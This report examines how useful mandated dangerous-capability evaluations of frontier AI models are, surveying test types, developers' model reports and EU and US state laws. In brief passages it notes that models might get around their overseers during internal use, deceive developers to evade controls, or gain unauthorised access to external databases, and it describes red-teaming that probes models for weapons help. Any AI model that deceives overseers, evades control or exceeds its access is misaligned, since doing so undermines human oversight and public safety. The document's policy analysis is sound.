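# Mandated dangerous-capability evaluations: how useful is the evidence they produce across AI developers?

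## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and when their results are useful

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or mounting a serious cyberattack. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run most of these tests themselves. They publish the results with each major release in a system card or model card, both of which this report calls "model reports". Since 2023 several developers have also published safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger protections once a model reaches a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this activity as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn parts of it into law. A legal duty to test and report makes it more important that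 people outside the company can use the results, because some of them now have to act on what is reported.

Developers measure both a model's capability, meaning the most it can do, and the strength of its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and access limits that reduce what users can obtain. The two are easy to confuse. The nonprofit evaluator SecureBio tested an OpenAI model's safeguards by sending it high-risk and safe biology prompts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe ones. These figures don't measure how much the model knows about the questions it refused.

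### Four kinds of test

Question benchmarks are the cheapest kind of evaluation. A tester gives the model a fixed list of questions, and a program usually marks the answers. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of naming the capital of Laos. Many people who can't do this from memory will choose correctly from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, so a good score on the multiple-choice version supports only the claim that someone can pick out the answer. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top.

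In an agent task, the tester gives the model a goal and a set of tools and lets it work through the steps alone. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention by a person. In cybersecurity, the usual agent task is a capture-the-flag puzzle, a toy system with a planted weakness that people attack for fun or training. Every agent task needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, manages memory and records answers, and a poorly built harness can make a capable model look weak. Agent tasks are closer to real work than quiz questions, but long, messy ones yield few data points, and people have to read through what happened.

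Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with a model and with ordinary tools alone. The difference is the uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. With groups this small, one unusually able participant can shift the average. The same source lists no such trial at six other developers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that results depend on the choice of participants, time and tasks, and that decision-makers often rely on such studies without knowing where the studies'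 assumptions stop holding.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and probe the model for dangerous help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a benign version, in which five biologists, each with a partner skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic describes no team that worked without the model, so this last result is only the participants' opinion. More generally, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-team reports rarely establish what motivated people could do with a search engine. Red-teaming is still more flexible than a fixed test, because an expert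 can follow up a surprising answer. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or access.

### From a threat scenario to a release

Anthropic's model report of September 2026 is detailed enough for readers to follow one evaluation from start to finish. The evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do what with the model. In Anthropic's CB-1 scenario, a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, tries to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. CB-1 is also a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protections. A model reaches this threshold if it could "significantly help" such people.

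Evaluators can't test a model by letting someone build a weapon with it. The usual alternative, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice, is to ask experts which missing skills hold attackers back and then test whether the model supplies them. Anthropic used three automated tests for CB-1: a pair of long agent tasks on the planning needed to acquire a pathogen, a benchmark of virology questions with images, and a design task that checks whether the model can produce DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

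The tester then has to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra training and a computing budget, a process called elicitation. A model that refuses a question scores nothing on it, even if it is capable of answering. For several of these tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the training to refuse harmful requests but still occasionally refused. Testing also takes time. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, although a voluntary standard for evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 or more. Because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a safety buffer, with the warning threshold set some way below the level that would be dangerous.

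Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the agent tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It scored 0.58 on the virology questions, where human experts average 0.221. It met all five grading criteria on the DNA task for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic would need all ten to rate the result even "low concern".

None of these marks is the capability threshold itself, so someone still has to judge whether a model with such scores could significantly help a science graduate with bad intentions. Anthropic states in the summary at the front that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but concludes in the detailed section only that it "may cross" the threshold.

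The hedge is easier to understand if the automated tests are treated as rule-out tests, in which a low enough score counts as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A high score doesn't prove that the model has it. Someone who cannot pick Vientiane from four options as the capital of Laos almost certainly cannot recall it unaided, but someone who can pick it may or may not be able to. When a model scores too high on such a test, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the ability, but still has no proof of danger. This happened at two companies in 2025. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science training. OpenAI applied its own "High" biological safeguards to GPT-5 while stating in its *GPT-5* model report that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had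 reached the threshold. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in its new family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card*.

The last step is the release decision. Anthropic released one underlying model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, for the public, has filters on high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests, and Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser filters. Both also have real-time classifiers, a bug bounty, plans for responding quickly to newly found ways around the safeguards, and security against model theft. Anthropic considers the remaining risk low "but still not negligible". It had already applied this kind of protection to earlier models, so a slightly higher or lower score in September would probably not have changed anything.

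### Four conditions for useful evidence

Two results are comparable when a difference between them reflects the models rather than the test methods. Even results from a single company may not be comparable. Anthropic recently updated the software for its virology questions. Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new version, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 on the old one. Anthropic regards the shifts as too small to matter for CB-1, which seems fair, but which model ranks higher depends on the version of the software. Test methods differ more between companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds biological evaluations hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats all vary.

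Evidence is analysable when outsiders have enough detail to check the reasoning and reuse the numbers, including the model version, the number of attempts, who took part and how the graders marked. Reporting standards such as STREAM set a minimum for this detail, which even a long report can lack. Google published 217 pages on the safety and security of Gemini 4 Argon, but Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often met scores with no way to tell what they meant. Anthropic showed each red-team expert's rating separately, so a reader can see how few experts there were. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the verdict on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, notes that the human exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts and that only three assessed chemistry. Two of those three rated the model level with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third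 gave it zero.

Validity is the degree to which a result supports the claim that someone draws from it about real-world danger. The DNA-screening task produces comparable scores, at least within one company, but their validity is poor. Anthropic used the same ten pathogens and the same five criteria for its models, so anyone can compare the scores. But the company doubts that they indicate whether the designs would work in a laboratory. The automatic grading can pass designs that would do nothing and reject workable approaches, so a low score is poor grounds for ruling out danger. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

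A test is relevant to a decision if at least one of its possible results would change what somebody does. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a description of an ambitious test that does not yet meet this condition. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, had OpenAI's model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The work would have taken weeks in a real laboratory, and no human steered the model once a run began. The test is much closer to real laboratory work than a quiz is, but OpenAI had not decided what score would be worrying, so no score could trigger a response. The test may still have been worth running, because it is hard to choose a sensible threshold for a task that nobody has tried.

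Meeting one condition can also make it harder to meet another. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether the same model would volunteer dangerous ideas in response to open-ended prompts, and published only their overall conclusion that the model was weak at this. The company withheld the details because they could guide someone towards causing harm. This is a serious reason, but it means outsiders cannot examine how the experts reached their conclusion.

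### Who has to use the results

A developer deciding whether to release a model can see all of its own published and unpublished data and has little need to compare itself with rivals. It mostly compares the new model with its own earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a model that scores consistently below one already judged safe can be released without more intensive testing. The developer needs valid results and a clear link between those results and action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. These decision-makers can also tolerate an ambiguous result, because they can add safeguards and release the model anyway.

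A regulator checking compliance must establish whether the developer tested properly and then did what its framework or the law requires, so it needs evidence it can examine in detail. GovAI notes that the European rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that regulators have little information about how a worrying finding is reported up within a company. Independent testers could fill some of the gap, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that they often get limited access, little information and little time. Because the European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, the paper proposes three levels, ranging from use of the model as a closed box with minimal background information to full inspection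 of its inner workings.

A public body that wants to estimate risk across the industry, such as a government AI security institute, needs more from the evidence than other users do. The results must be valid, open to analysis and comparable, and a lack of comparability hurts this user most. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold describe roughly the same danger, a model that gives real help to a person without specialist training. In the two verdicts above, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past its threshold and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as past its own, though neither company was sure. An analyst can conclude that the two companies could not rule out the danger, but can't tell which model would help a novice more, or by how much.

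Safeguards need the same treatment, and they change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts that SecureBio now sends repeatedly to models from ten developers. Most results held steady between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, a change that would not appear in a model report written at launch.

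## What the laws require developers to test and report

As of December 2026, one European law and three American state laws place safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. The European law is the European Union's AI Act (2024), whose Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce the article since August 2026. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply, and the code's safety and security chapter covers these models.

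California became the first state to legislate when its governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and then, in March 2026, amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, had passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's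 duties start in stages from that month, so only the European and Californian duties apply so far.

The three state laws share most of their wording. All cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In 2026, California also passed two acts on outside auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which appear in the last row of the table below.

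| Law | Must developers test? | Does the law fix the method? | Who runs the tests? | Who receives the results, and in what detail? | Must anyone combine results across developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Yes, including adversarial testing | No. The Act calls for "standardised protocols", but none exists yet | The developer and, under the code, outside evaluators, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office gets a detailed report on each model. The public gets a summary where it is needed | No |
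| California SB 53 | Indirectly. Large developers must follow their own published framework | No | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The public gets summaries for each new model. The Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries on internal use | Only incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Indirectly, as in California | No, though the regulator may add reporting rules | As in California | As in California, with an office in the Department of Financial Services as the recipient | Only incident reports. The office may add other information |
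| Illinois SB 315 | Indirectly, as in California | No | The developer. From 2028 an independent auditor checks compliance | The public gets machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit. The state gets the redacted audit and confidential summaries on internal use | Only incident reports. The agency may add other information |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Not for developers | An independent organisation, if a developer chooses to use one | No developer has to commission an assessment | Participation is voluntary, so there would be no complete set to combine |

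### In the states, a duty to follow one's own plan

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write and publish a safety framework, but none of them requires a particular test. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and how it uses the assessments in release decisions. The company must then comply with its framework. A breach can cost up to $1 million in California. New York and Illinois raise the limit to $3 million for repeat violations.

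In practice this comes close to a duty to test, because it is hard for a developer to describe how it assesses a model without assessing it. But the developer decides what counts as an assessment, and no official has to approve the framework in advance. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify what they claim. California still has to settle how detailed a framework must be.

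The laws therefore fall short of their stated aims. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature declares that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary because not all developers report enough. New York's findings are nearly identical. The operative provisions make reporting mandatory and forbid materially false statements, but they do very little to standardise the reports.

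The three states share a definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets the outer limit of what developers have to report. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

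Read literally, the cyberattack clause doesn't cover an attack in which a hacker directs a model through each step, however much the model helps, because the hacker is providing human oversight. Many developers test for this kind of help and may well keep publishing the results, but the definition doesn't clearly require them to.

The definition also excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The legal question is therefore partly about uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what people could get without it. None of the three laws requires a test that makes this comparison. A developer could report a high score on a virology quiz, or argue that the answers were all in textbooks, without running a study with human participants.

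### In Europe, a duty to test with no fixed test

Article 55 requires testing more directly. A developer must evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing such as red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. A developer that did no testing would break the law even if its own framework required none, and the Commission could fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

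The word "standardised" is difficult to apply because no harmonised standard yet specifies how to run a dangerous-capability evaluation. Under the Act, European standards bodies are supposed to write harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. Until one covers these evaluations, Article 55 allows developers to rely on the code of practice. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

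The code is much more specific than the American laws about what developers must examine. Signatories must assess every covered model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Their evaluations must be rigorous and at least state of the art, with adequate elicitation. But the code lists question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies only as examples of suitable methods, and it doesn't specify the questions, the harness or the number of attempts allowed.

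For now, then, the call for standardised protocols works as a quality requirement that the Commission has to judge case by case. The Commission can argue that a developer's test was out of date or badly run, but it can't point to a protocol that the developer should have followed. Two developers could both comply with tests that have nothing in common. The Act's annex on technical documentation seems to allow for this, because it requires results based on public protocols "or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies". GovAI's finding that the European rules leave developers considerable discretion fits this reading.

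Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. In principle, it could compare several companies' models by having the same team test them on the same tasks. No American state law expressly gives officials such a power. But the Commission has no duty to use it, and Article 92 was written for investigating particular cases, so it is poorly suited to routine comparison across the industry.

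### Who sees the results

In the three states, results reach outsiders by two routes, the first of which is publication. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these summaries in an ordinary model report. California and Illinois encourage disclosures that match the industry's best practice but don't require them. None of the three laws specifies what a summary must contain at a minimum, so a developer can leave out the number of attempts, the elicitation method and the pass mark.

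A developer can also redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It then has to describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The statutes don't expressly entitle officials to read that text, although an attorney general who sued the developer might be able to obtain it.

The second route is confidential and covers a different risk. Developers use their models inside the company, sometimes long before release, and a model might get around the staff who oversee it. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, by default every three months. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. In New York and Illinois, state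 officials must agree to the change.

New York also lets its office share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. California's law lets officials share incident reports and reports from employees, but it has no matching provision for these summaries and restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. If several states wanted to study developers' internal assessments together, New York could contribute its copies more easily than California.

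Illinois also requires the public summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could spare researchers from copying numbers out of long documents by hand. However, the law doesn't define a common set of fields, so two developers' files may record entirely different information. The duty to publish summaries also has no start date of its own. On a plain reading, it begins with the Act in January 2027, even though developers don't need to have the framework that the assessments are supposed to follow until a year later.

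In Europe, developers that sign the code must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, though they can submit it slightly later in some cases. The report covers the evaluations, their results and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Officials can check the scores against these samples, which they could not do with only a summary. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish a summarised version only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

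### What outside auditors check

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer published, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

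The auditor must report whether the developer substantially met its legal duties, where it departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor does not have to repeat any evaluation or judge whether it was a sensible one, so a developer that promised a weak test and ran it as promised could pass. But the auditor could catch failures that outsiders currently can't see, such as a test that the developer described in its framework and then skipped.

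The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still make the redactions the Act allows. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests. Its drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes have one, but it is unclear how they would get it.

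California's two acts on auditing create no comparable duty. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) date both acts to 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models, with rules on the organisations' expertise and methods. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two acts may make it easier to find a competent auditor, including for the Illinois audits, but SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire one.

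### What officials must combine

No law in the table requires anyone to combine evaluation results from different developers. The states do require annual reports that combine information about "critical safety incidents", with the companies' names removed. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's from January 2029.

These reports may contain little, because only four kinds of incident qualify. The first is when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and this leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and the third is a catastrophic risk that comes true. The fourth is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic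 risk. Singer and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. A break-in like that, with nobody hurt and modest damage, would count only if it involved this kind of deception.

The annual reports in New York and Illinois must also include any information that the office or agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Officials could use this clause to compare developers' published test results, provided that they revealed no trade secrets and did not endanger security. The RAISE Act also allows New York's office to consider additional reporting requirements. The office could try to use this power to make every developer state the same facts about each test, without a new law. California's emergency office has no comparable power over the content of model reports.

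### Voluntary arrangements and bills

Two federal arrangements from 2026, the executive order of 2 June and the White House Accord of 29 September, are voluntary for developers, so a company can decline to take part without breaking a legal duty to test or report.

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a more ambitious proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Large developers would report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, to a federal under secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The largest developers would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier.

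This verifier would have a broader task than the Illinois auditor because it would judge the developer's plan as well as whether the developer follows it. It would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and protections reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. All the large developers would also send their reports to a single federal recipient, but neither change would standardize their tests.

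A federal law could displace some of the state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules instead of compliance with its entire Act, but only if those rules also required independent audits of how developers assess catastrophic risk.

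Several other texts were still proposals in December 2026, including the American AI Security Act (introduced on 10 November), a draft bill from Anthropic, a framework from Senator Cantwell and the recommendations that California issued on 18 November.

### Reports from five developers

Suppose that five large developers each release one model in 2028, when all the Illinois duties will be in force, and that the laws have not changed by then.

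The AI Office in Brussels would have the most information. If all five developers had signed the code, it would have five full reports, with methods, results and samples of what the models wrote, and it could question the developers or test the models itself. It could judge whether each company had done its work properly. But to say which model was the most dangerous, it would first have to work out how far the five different sets of tests measured the same thing.

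If all five companies kept to the quarterly default, California's emergency office would receive up to twenty confidential summaries a year on internal use. For the five released models, the law would give the office only the test results that the public could download. New York's office would be in the same position unless it had used its power to ask for more.

Illinois would also have those summaries, along with five redacted audits and five machine-readable files. The audits would help state officials check whether each company had kept its promises. An analyst could easily load the files into one table, but it might contain five virology knowledge scores from five tests that share no questions.

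## Four views on mandated evaluation evidence

Five developers might report five virology scores from unrelated tests. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether this matters and, if it does, who should fix it. Some think developers should keep choosing their own methods, provided they disclose what they did. Others want common reporting and pooled data, and others want someone other than the developer to run the tests. Sceptics doubt that capability tests can support decisions about catastrophic risk at all, whoever runs them. Few people hold exactly one of these views, but each can be defended separately.

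### Let developers choose their methods and disclose them

AI changes so fast that a rule written today may lock in a method that doesn't work, but waiting for better science leaves people unprotected. In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma because it produces evidence that policymakers can use later. They would let developers, who have much of the technical expertise, choose the methods, as long as they disclose their evidence and public bodies can check it.

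This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which appeared three months before SB 53 became law. The report warns that "transparency alone is insufficient" and points to tobacco companies, which misled the public despite the available evidence. ARI, an advocacy group, quotes this passage in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) to criticize SB 53 itself. It argues that without a firm requirement for third-party checks, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The objection has some force, because California's officials receive little information about a released model's test results beyond what the public can download.

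The argument for tolerating rough methods goes back to Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), which compares AI with industries where risk assessment is mature. Nuclear regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core. Drug regulators generally look for studies of a medicine's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. AI has no similarly short list of things to measure, so to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon, an assessor would want to know which stages of the work it speeds up, for which weapons and which people, and by how much. Karnofsky suspects that nobody can answer such questions well until models that pose the danger already exist, and he thinks mature risk management could take decades.

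Karnofsky proposes instead that risk management be developed the way technology companies develop products. A company publishes an early and openly incomplete version of its practices, uses it, notices what goes wrong and revises it. Google DeepMind did this in early 2024 with a safety framework that it called exploratory. Karnofsky asks critics to worry less about how rigorous such documents are and more about how often companies revise them, and whether companies list open questions and eventually resolve them. He thinks governments should encourage this process and avoid both detailed rules and passive waiting.

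Karnofsky was writing about voluntary commitments, and he thought that even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards could be a mistake. His argument still suits the American state laws, which let developers revise their frameworks. But the comparison with products is weak in one respect. Users will tell a company within days that its app is bad, but a company that runs a bad test for help with bioweapons may never find out, because the event the test is meant to prevent is very rare. Most of the correction has to come from outside experts, who need to know how the company ran the test, so this approach depends heavily on what developers disclose.

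Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that there were no real incidents to learn from. By November 2026, Singer and colleagues could cite models that had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, so evaluators can now compare at least some cybersecurity tests with real events. For biological weapons, Karnofsky's argument seems to hold almost unchanged.

Singer and colleagues want California to go beyond SB 53 by building up its capacity for evaluation and making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since finishing work on their report, one of them has joined the California office that receives developers' summaries, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to send them.

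According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, a mandate adds little. One can support "trust but verify" without accepting his claim about incentives, since verification is meant to detect when those incentives have failed.

### Require common reporting and pool the results

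Developers often write up their safety tests in the style of scientific papers, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that these reports frequently omit basic details. Scientific results earn trust because other people can examine the work, repeat it and build on it, which they can't do without those details. They give the example of a public benchmark on laboratory protocols that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the new score only if OpenAI documents what it changed.

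STREAM sets rules for reporting an evaluation and leaves the choice of test to the developer. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and the AI companies. The first version covers only question-based benchmarks in chemistry and biology. A report that follows it gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the performance of human experts, or explains why a human comparison would not make sense. It also states what result, if any, would have counted as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

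McCaslin and colleagues agree with Karnofsky that the science is young, but conclude that it therefore needs peer review and learning between organisations more than an established field does. Neither can happen, they argue, if each company leaves out different facts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) adds that several developers already share many details with particular outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, and that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. McCaslin and colleagues also expect a template to save time, because several teams often write a model report together under commercial deadlines. Where a detail could help an attacker, they would have the developer show it to an independent body, which would vouch for it in the published report.

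A reader can use STREAM to judge one report at a time. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem of combining hundreds of results, using a shared file format and a public database. Each record lists who ran the test, whether they work for the developer, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. Contributors can attach every question and answer. Converters translate results from common testing software, so evaluators don't have to adopt a new harness. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 formats.

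A score can mislead without this context. One model has two published scores on the same general-knowledge benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers used different harnesses. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores and displays the discrepancy. It also accepts incomplete records, since a stricter rule would exclude much of the existing evidence. Batzner and colleagues also argue that everyone who works with evaluations needs such a database, but no single organisation gains enough from it to build it alone. They rely on volunteers, but the same reasoning would support public funding or a legal duty to contribute.

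Neither group says that separate testing is worthless without these reforms. The stronger position, which extends their reasoning, is that governments should require separate tests only alongside common reporting, shared methods and pooled data. It follows from their argument if the mandate is meant to inform governments about risk across the industry, but less clearly if it is meant to make each company examine its own model carefully.

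The demand for shared methods also goes beyond what either paper proposes. To meet it, governments would need either a common protocol for how every developer must run a test, or a few anchor tasks that every developer includes in its tests so that analysts can place different tests on one scale.

### Have someone else run the tests

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants the government to examine powerful models before anyone can use them. When the White House issued its voluntary order in June 2026, he complained that it "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In November he said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. His bill would have the National Security Agency review each model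 within 30 days, with one possible extension. He says he doesn't want to stop AI, and told reporters that the aim is to deploy it safely "with warning signs flashing red" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

The point about clearances is serious, because whether a model's answer would really help someone make a weapon can depend on classified knowledge that a private tester may not have. But an intelligence agency may keep its findings secret too. The government could then compare models, but outside researchers would learn nothing they could check.

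In his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposes a different tester, a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because first-rate staff and large-scale testing are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts. Hassabis co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, though he stepped down from running Google's AI work in August 2026, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

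The body would first set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers of those models would voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and look for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was at stake. Once the procedure was shown to work, frontier models would have to pass it before being released in the United States.

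Hassabis wants the body to update its tests often, perhaps quarterly at first. It would start by consulting developers about the tests, and later write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't tune their models to pass. He also wants it to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Although he doesn't mention it, a single tester that gave every model the same tasks would also remove much of the comparability problem.

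The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued for a stronger measure, a federal agency like the aviation regulator with legal power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the leaders' shared support for independent testing as a break with the industry's old standard of self-reporting.

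Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, Stan (2026) reported its planned name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

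A body that is funded by the largest developers and decides who may release a model could be suspected of shutting out their competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, raised the same worry when Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate, Ferguson said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. TechCentral also points out that Hassabis wants his standards to cover every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

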